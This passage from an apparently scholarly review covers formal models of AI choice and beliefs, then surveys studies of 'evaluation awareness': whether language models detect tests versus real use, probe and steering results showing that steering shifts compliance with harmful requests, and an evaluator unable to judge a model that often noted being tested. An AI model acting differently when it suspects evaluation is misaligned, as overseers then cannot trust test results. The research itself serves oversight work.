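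These choices still can't separate the agent's beliefs from its tastes, because doubling its utilities in one state has the same effect on $V$ as doubling the probability of that state. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski 2013) points out this problem in the standard representations and solves it by letting the choice of menu depend on observable conditions. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver 2013) adds data on what the agent later chooses from its menu. The combined data identify the probabilities and can also reveal states that the agent overlooked. If the shop agent sees no value in keeping supplier C on its list, but then picks C in one month out of five when C happens to be there, it failed to anticipate those months. An operator who can run a program repeatedly could collect both kinds of data fairly easily. Piermont and colleagues show that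 sequences of consumption over time can replace the lotteries if the agent's preferences don't change between periods.

The states are an unusual kind of belief because they describe preferences the agent might have, not the events that might cause them. The shop agent could value a long list of suppliers without being able to name anything that might go wrong with any of them. Dekel and colleagues were interested in agents like this because they wanted to model people who know that they can't foresee everything.

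### An AI that misreads the menu

The theories so far assume that the agent and the theorist agree about which items are on the menu. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) drops this assumption. In its example, a user asks an AI for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The AI defines economics more broadly than the user does and recommends an article from a political science journal.

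Formally, $X$ is a finite set of options and $c(S)$ is the AI's recommendation from menu $S$. The AI replaces $S$ with its own reading $I(S)$, another non-empty set of options, and recommends its favourite option in $I(S)$. The user sees only the recommendation, which need not be in $S$. The one restriction is monotonicity:

$$S\subseteq T\ \Rightarrow\ I(S)\subseteq I(T)$$

If an AI counts economics as part of social science, it must therefore interpret a request about social science as covering everything it considers economics. Kops and Tsakas regard this as the minimum that training should achieve.

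Monotonicity lets an observer infer preferences from recommendations. If the AI recommends $x$ from $S$, then $x$ is in its reading of $S$, and so also in its reading of any menu $T$ that contains $S$. If it recommends a different option $y$ from $T$, it must prefer $y$ to $x$. The testable condition, called No Shifted Cycles, is that preferences inferred this way never form a cycle. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations fits some monotonic reading and some strict ranking exactly when it meets this condition. Their proof constructs a reading in which each menu $T$ is read as everything the AI recommends from $T$ or from any smaller menu inside it.

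Three recommendations are enough to violate the condition. Suppose the AI recommends the large order when that is the only option, the small order when the menu has both, and the large order again when the menu also includes asking the manager. The first switch reveals that it prefers small to large and the second reveals the opposite, so no monotonic misreading can explain the three recommendations.

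The condition doesn't guarantee that an observer can recover the AI's preferences or how it reads the options. Suppose three AIs all rank asking the manager first, the large order second and the small order last. The first reads "ask" as "small". The second reads "ask" as "large", "large" as "small" and "small" as "ask". The third skips "ask" whenever the menu contains anything else.

| Menu | Reads "ask" as "small" | Swaps the names | Skips "ask" |
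|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Small | Large | Ask |
| Large | Large | Small | Large |
| Small | Small | Ask | Small |
| Ask, large | Large | Large | Large |
| Ask, small | Small | Ask | Small |
| Large, small | Large | Ask | Large |
| All three | Large | Ask | Large |

The AI that reads "ask" as "small" never recommends asking. Its recommendations show only that it prefers the large order to the small one, so asking could come anywhere in its ranking. If the AI ranks asking first and the user ranks it last, she might still be happy with every recommendation from the full menu and never learn that they disagree. Kops and Tsakas conclude more generally that an AI's recommendations can match a user's preferences even when its own preferences do not.

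The AI that skips "ask" raises a more serious problem. Its recommendations meet the condition, so the model can represent them, but the representation is wrong. The AI recommends asking when nothing else is available, so by monotonicity "ask" must be in its reading of every menu that contains it. Since it recommends something else from every larger menu, the observer concludes that it considers asking each time and likes it least, when asking is actually its favourite option. As with the shop agent, an option could go unchosen because the agent dislikes it or because the agent doesn't consider it, and here the monotonicity assumption leads the observer to the wrong explanation. Attention often violates monotonicity, because an agent can overlook an item on a long list that it would notice on a shorter one.

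### When the preference is unique

Kops and Tsakas obtain a unique preference by strengthening the assumption to double monotonicity:

$$S\subseteq T\ \iff\ I(S)\subseteq I(T)$$

If the AI's reading of one menu is contained in its reading of another, the first menu must now actually be part of the second. The AI that reads "ask" as "small" fails this test because it reads the menus "ask" and "small" identically. The AI that swaps the names passes. Its recommendations from the three one-item menus reveal how it reads each name, and those from the larger menus then reveal its ranking. For example, it recommends "large" from the menu "ask", so it reads "ask" as "large". It recommends "ask" from the menu "ask, small", so it prefers asking to ordering large.

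Kops and Tsakas prove that the only readings that satisfy double monotonicity are relabellings, in which the AI swaps the names of options but never drops, adds or merges any. Such an AI can still give useless advice. The AI in the table, for example, recommends asking when the menu contains only the two orders.

To prevent this, Kops and Tsakas add idempotence, $I(I(S))=I(S)$, which means that interpreting a menu a second time changes nothing. A relabelling with this property must leave every name unchanged, so $I(S)=S$ for every menu. The AI then satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual test of rational choice in economics. Under this axiom, if the AI ever recommends $x$ when $y$ is available, it never recommends $y$ when $x$ is available. They also claim the converse, but that needs an extra assumption. For example, an AI that reads single items correctly but recommends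 asking from every menu of two or more satisfies the axiom as they define it, even though it recommends asking from a menu that contains only the two orders.

The guarantee of a unique preference therefore applies only to AIs that make no mistakes or make one peculiar kind of mistake. It doesn't cover an AI that overlooks an option, which is the case that matters most for the shop agent.

### Menus that arrive as text

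A language model receives a text description of its options rather than the set itself, so it is natural to model how it might misread that description. But the function $c$ in Kops and Tsakas's model takes the set itself as input. "The three cheapest flights" and a list of those same three flights are the same menu, so the AI must give the same recommendation for both. The model cannot represent an AI whose recommendations differ between the two or depend on the order of the list. The programs of Blume and colleagues are better suited to this, because each description is a separate object and the agent's theory determines which descriptions are equivalent.

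Monotonicity is also doubtful for many deployed systems. Kops and Tsakas suggest that the reading $I(S)$ could represent a retrieval step, in which a system looks up relevant documents before it answers. Retrieval systems commonly return a fixed number of documents, so a search of the social sciences might return ten papers that include none of the ten from a search of economics. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, and Kops and Tsakas mention random choice as a natural extension of their model.

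A theory could combine the two approaches by modeling an agent that has preferences over descriptions and may also misread them. The theorist would then have even more freedom to explain away the agent's choices, and so would need independent evidence about how the agent reads descriptions.

### More choices than anyone can observe

All these theories need a great deal of data. With 20 options there are over a million menus, and the theorem of Kops and Tsakas assumes a recommendation from every menu. The number of programs grows even faster. With two primitive choices and five independent tests, there are $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) programs that differ in what they do. There are infinitely many menus of lotteries.

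Blume and colleagues anticipate the objection by requiring preferences only over whatever set of programs the theorist has available, but they give up uniqueness. The objection is also weaker for software than for people, since a developer can reset a system and query it thousands of times. Refuting a model also takes far less data than identifying one, as the three recommendations about the large and small orders showed.

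Satisfying these axioms may not establish much. Blume and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Grabiszewski that almost any reasonably consistent preferences in a finite problem can be represented as maximizing expected utility over some larger set of states. Similarly, Gorno's *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (2016) relaxes both of Kreps's substantive axioms and still finds an additive representation for rankings of finite menus. The existence of a derived model is therefore weak evidence that an agent has anything like beliefs. A theorist learns more by fixing the states or the agent's theory in advance and checking whether the agent's choices fit.

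### States that the system may not compute

A derived state space may also correspond to nothing inside the system. Blume and colleagues describe a trader who prefers \$50,000 to 100 shares of Alphabet, and the shares to nothing. The trader's language contains no tests. If \$50,000 and nothing are the only outcomes, a single state can't represent these preferences, because the shares would have to be worth the same as one outcome or the other. Two equally likely states can represent them if the shares pay \$50,000 in one state and nothing in the other. A theorist might label these states "good investment" and "bad investment", but this trader has no such concepts. A second trader who does think about whether Alphabet is a good investment could have the same representation.

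Blume and colleagues suggest that the representation can reveal something about an agent's limitations when the tests are in the agent's own language, but they don't claim that it describes how anyone thinks. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether their agent foresees its subjective states or only behaves as if it did. Whether the representation describes the agent's actual thinking doesn't affect predictions of its choices between the same options, but it matters when a developer wants to change what the system believes. Telling the second trader that Alphabet is a bad investment should lower the price it will pay, whereas the first trader couldn't use the information.

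The derivation also starts from a list written by someone other than the agent. Blume and colleagues assume a set of primitive choices, and Kops and Tsakas assume the set $X$. As with the theorems about robust agents, a theorist who leaves the option of asking the manager off the list will see no sign that it is missing, while including it brings the option to the agent's attention.

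## What is known about such beliefs in trained language models

Researchers can learn about a language model's beliefs from more than its choices. They can ask the model what it believes, read the activity inside the network as it works, and change that activity to see whether the output changes. All three methods bear on the factual question behind the dispute, which is whether trained systems hold stable beliefs about their own situation that guide their choices. Most of the recent experiments concern a model's belief about whether it is in a test or in ordinary use.

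### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that theorems that derive beliefs from preferences will work on language models, because it isn't clear that these models have preferences and an experimenter can't pay one for winning a bet. But the experimenter can inspect and edit the whole network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation that marks a claim as true or false and that the network uses when producing text. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small separate model that estimates the belief from some of the network's internal activity, without access to the text.

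"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four standards, each of which a representation can meet to some degree. Suppose the shop agent's network contains a feature that represents "the manager knows the demand". The feature is accurate if it is usually on when the manager knows the demand. It is coherent if it stays the same when the claim is reworded and follows logic, for example by turning off for "the manager doesn't know the demand". It is uniform if the same way of reading the network also works for claims about suppliers or prices. The agent uses the feature if switching it on makes the agent more likely to ask.

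Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to identify a belief in a model. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. Its accuracy was above 80% on common facts but fell to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences containing "not". The probe was detecting something that coincided with truth only in the original data. Coherence is too weak a test because other properties, such as "true in some imaginary world", obey the same logic as truth.

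Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard fits poorly with beliefs about one's own situation, because they want to start with settled facts and look for systematically false beliefs later, while false beliefs are the most important ones for formal agent models. They also leave open whether a belief has to last, which matters for a model that keeps no memory between conversations.

### Asking a model whether it is in a test

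In 2024, the Situational Awareness Dataset included short excerpts that a model had to classify as coming from testing or from use. A year later, Joe Needham and colleagues built a benchmark for this question alone, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript looks more like a test to the model than a randomly chosen ordinary one does:

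$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(s_{\text{test}}>s_{\text{use}})+\tfrac12\Pr(s_{\text{test}}=s_{\text{use}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best of Needham and colleagues' nine models reached 0.83.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method and applied it to 12 models, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark. Its score $s$ was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones, so later models may do better still.

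These scores don't show that the models have the right probabilities. Li and colleagues chose AUROC because a question that mentions evaluation may raise every score, and raising them all equally leaves the AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, the AUROC can't reveal a model that suspects a test far too often. In a side experiment, six models judged transcripts of real agent sessions, and their average score was about 0.5. An agent that maximises expected utility needs the probability itself. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a test, and a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of ordinary conversations. The probability that a flagged conversation is a test is then

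$$\frac{0.8\times0.001}{0.8\times0.001+0.2\times0.999}\approx0.004$$

The models also respond partly to writing style. Which model wrote an ordinary transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated one Claude model's transcripts as the most like real use. Li and colleagues offer a correction for this, but the range from 0.76 to 0.89 does not include that correction.

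The answers are not always coherent either. On two benchmarks of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 flagged at most 5% of transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. It may have taken the question about motive to be about the person in the scenario. If not, its answers contradict each other, because they imply that most of these conversations come from a test but almost none are meant to test anything.

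This work bears on the question of which occasion the agent is choosing on. If a language model couldn't tell tests from real use at all, a theorist would put both in one information set, like the two exits in the absent-minded driver problem. Since language models can partly tell them apart, the standard formal model can describe the results so far by treating "test" as a hidden state and the transcript as evidence about it. But that description assumes the agent assigns a single probability to being in a test, and GPT-5.4's answers imply at least two.

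The method also can't show that the model would have thought of the possibility of a test without being asked. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound. In Steele and Stefánsson's terms, a model that recognises tests only when asked about them may be unaware of the possibility the rest of the time.

### What models mention unasked

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes mention that they might be under evaluation. Li and colleagues cite three reports of this. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluation in up to a third of runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a 2026 report, similar reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 from training aimed only at its capabilities.

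A rise from 20% to 80% in how often a model mentions being tested could mean that it came to think of tests more often, that it gave them a higher probability, or that it wrote down more of what it was already computing. The first would be a growth in awareness and the second a change in belief, but the remarks alone don't show which of the three occurred. Silence is no better as evidence, because models that don't write out their reasoning mention evaluation less than 1% of the time but don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of it.

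*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned evaluation too often for the tests to be reliable.

### Reading the network's activity

Heidari and colleagues compared what six open-weight models wrote with what a probe could read inside them. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task and different framings, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". If $a_\ell(x)$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ after the last word of prompt $x$, the average difference

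$$v_\ell=\frac1{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{use}})-a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}})\big)$$

gives a direction. The further a new prompt's activity lies along it, the more the prompt resembles ordinary use. On 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 from real users, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 for every model. At some other layers it was below chance.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues generated three responses to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts and had another model rate how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. For every model, at least 93.9% of responses showed none. The probe did not predict which responses were the exceptions. Its correlation with the ratings was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six models it was weaker than the best correlation with a random direction.

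They also followed the signal through the training of the Olmo 3 models, whose intermediate versions are public. The signal was already present after the first stage, in which a network only learns to predict text. The next stage, training on example responses, made the signal clearer and shifted its direction, which barely changed in later training. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues report in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the internal signal follows a power law in model size across 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters.

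But a probe that separates benchmark questions from chat may have learned only the format of benchmark questions. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by varying format and context separately. She trained one probe on the usual benchmark questions and ordinary chat, and another on all four kinds of prompt below.

| Prompt | Context | Usual probe flags as evaluation | Probe trained on all four |
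|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening line from a dialogue test | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user prompt | Use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary prompt rewritten as a benchmark question | Use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe tracked the format of the prompts almost perfectly but did not track their context. It misclassified the multiple-choice question in the last row, which a person might also take for a test. It also misclassified every dialogue prompt, which is a more serious failure.

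Devbunova concludes that the network does contain a signal for context, which a probe can find once format no longer reveals the answer. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. All the dialogue prompts came from one dataset and all the ordinary prompts from another, so the second probe may have learned to recognise the datasets. It also failed the standard of uniformity, because it flagged none of the 920 prompts from well-known safety benchmarks.

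Heidari and colleagues avoid part of the problem by pairing prompts that have the same content and style. They acknowledge that their test prompts still differ in topic, style and length.

### Whether the signal guides choices

For the formal views, the most important standard is whether the agent uses a representation, because one that never affects a choice has no place in a theory of choice. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared stated answers, internal signals and behaviour across 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. When asked to classify transcripts, 24 of the models did better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's data, where a transcript's format doesn't help classify it, the best score fell to 0.622.

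Models' answers often disagreed with what a probe could detect in their internal activity. When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of prompts, one version of Google's Gemma 2 became less accurate at saying whether the prompts were tests, dropping from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original wording still distinguished tests from other prompts almost perfectly after the rewording, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. By the standard of coherence, the internal signal is therefore a better candidate for the model's belief than its answer. However, the rewording didn't change what the prompts were about, so the probe may have been detecting their subject matter instead of whether they were tests.

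Changing the signal is the most direct test. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding the evaluation direction to its activations at three layers. In one task, the steered model labelled every deployment prompt an evaluation. On 200 harmful requests, its compliance rate moved by 7.5 percentage points, rising when it was steered towards "evaluation" and falling when it was steered towards "deployment". Random directions had no such effect. In other models, steering at a single layer did very little.

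Heidari and colleagues found that steering also changes what models write. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average awareness rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, by about 0.2 in one model, 0.7 in another and 1.5 in a third. A fourth model responded erratically and sometimes produced nothing. So the signal can make a model mention tests, even though its natural level hardly predicts whether the model will. One explanation is that steering pushes the signal outside its normal range, where it may have more effect than it does in ordinary operation.

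Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% when the introduction described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it mentioned a grader. Both introductions reduced compliance, but they should have had opposite effects if a belief about being in a test guided the models' refusals.

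Perhaps each message simply made the stakes seem higher. The result is also hard to reconcile with the steering experiment, where steering Llama towards "evaluation" made it less cautious. The first result is an average over many models and the second comes from one, so they don't strictly conflict. But they don't support the idea that a single belief has the same effect everywhere.

Nayan and colleagues correlated six measures of evaluation awareness across their models. The only significant correlation among the 15 pairs was that models better at spotting tests were less affected by how a harmful request was introduced. Skill at classifying transcripts had almost no correlation with the strength of the internal signal ($-0.11$). With about 35 models, only correlations larger than about 0.33 are significant, so the study could have missed weaker ones. But if the six measures reflected a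 single underlying trait, more than one pair should still have correlated strongly.

Models that give the agent its own diagram face a problem if a network's statements, internal signals and actions can each change without the others, because the theorist then has to decide which of them the diagram describes. Foxabbott and colleagues, for example, derive both the AI's report and its expectations from one diagram. The results fit better with a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues left open, that a learned agent runs on a collection of heuristics. The steering results are the main evidence against this.

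### True structure or shortcuts

Evaluation awareness concerns a single fact, but a subjective model also has to represent how things work. A network might predict well without doing so. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions long before Isaac Newton explained their motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on orbits learns the laws Newton used to explain them.

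Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. Its predicted forces were poor, although a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have picked up this task easily. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

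The general method is to see how a network extrapolates from a little new data. Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state of the world after a sequence of observations $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the network's output after further training on a small dataset $D$. For a world with finitely many states and yes-or-no outputs, the two measures are

$$\Pr\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),\qquad \Pr\big(\hat m_D(x)\ne\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big)$$

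The logs "three cartons arrived, two sold" and "one carton arrived" describe changes that leave a shop with the same stock. Suppose an experimenter gives each stock level an arbitrary label and shows the network a few labelled logs. The first measure checks whether the network gives these two logs the same label, as it should if it keeps track of stock, whatever labels the experimenter chose. The second measure detects a network that doesn't distinguish between stock levels, for example because it gives every log the same label.

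On the board game Othello, the networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, although different boards can allow the same moves. This is a coarser description of the world, like that of the driver in Garrabrant and colleagues' example who cared only about being on time. It is sufficient for predicting the next move, which the networks were trained to do, but not for any task that depends on the rest of the board.

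These results concern beliefs about the world and about the consequences of actions. They are evidence against assuming that a network that predicts well has learned a true model. They don't contradict the theorem that robust agents learn causal models, because that theorem requires an agent to perform well across many altered environments, and these networks weren't trained to do that. The results are also limited evidence about language models, because each network learned a single narrow domain that didn't include the network itself. In addition, a network could do poorly after further training because that training failed to use something the network did represent.

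### Choices that fit a utility function

The experiment most favourable to the standard model concerns preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses language models' choices across a wide range of scenarios to test whether their stated preferences fit a consistent utility function and whether that function has the expected-utility property. It finds that models' values become more coherent as their capabilities grow.

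A model can fail this test, because preferences over a fixed list of outcomes can be circular, and no utility function fits circular preferences. If more capable models pass more often, the axioms describe something that training tends to produce, as we would expect from Levine's argument from competition.

It is less clear how much this reveals about the agent behind the answers. *Utility Engineering* concerns stated preferences, and a model's statements about tests were a poor guide to both its internal signals and its behaviour. Using a single wording can also hide inconsistency. The patients who chose differently when given survival figures than when given mortality figures would look coherent to a researcher who used only one kind. And if a prompt states the odds of a gamble, the answer shows how the model uses those odds, not what odds it would have assigned unaided.

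A good fit also doesn't show which options the agent would consider on its own, because the prompts name the options. The closest evidence on this comes from *Ambig-SWE*, but its results are consistent with either an agent that doesn't consider asking or one that considers it and dislikes it. To tell these apart in the shop agent, a researcher could look for a representation of "ask the manager" in the network's activity before anyone mentions that option, then use steering to test whether the representation affects the agent's order.
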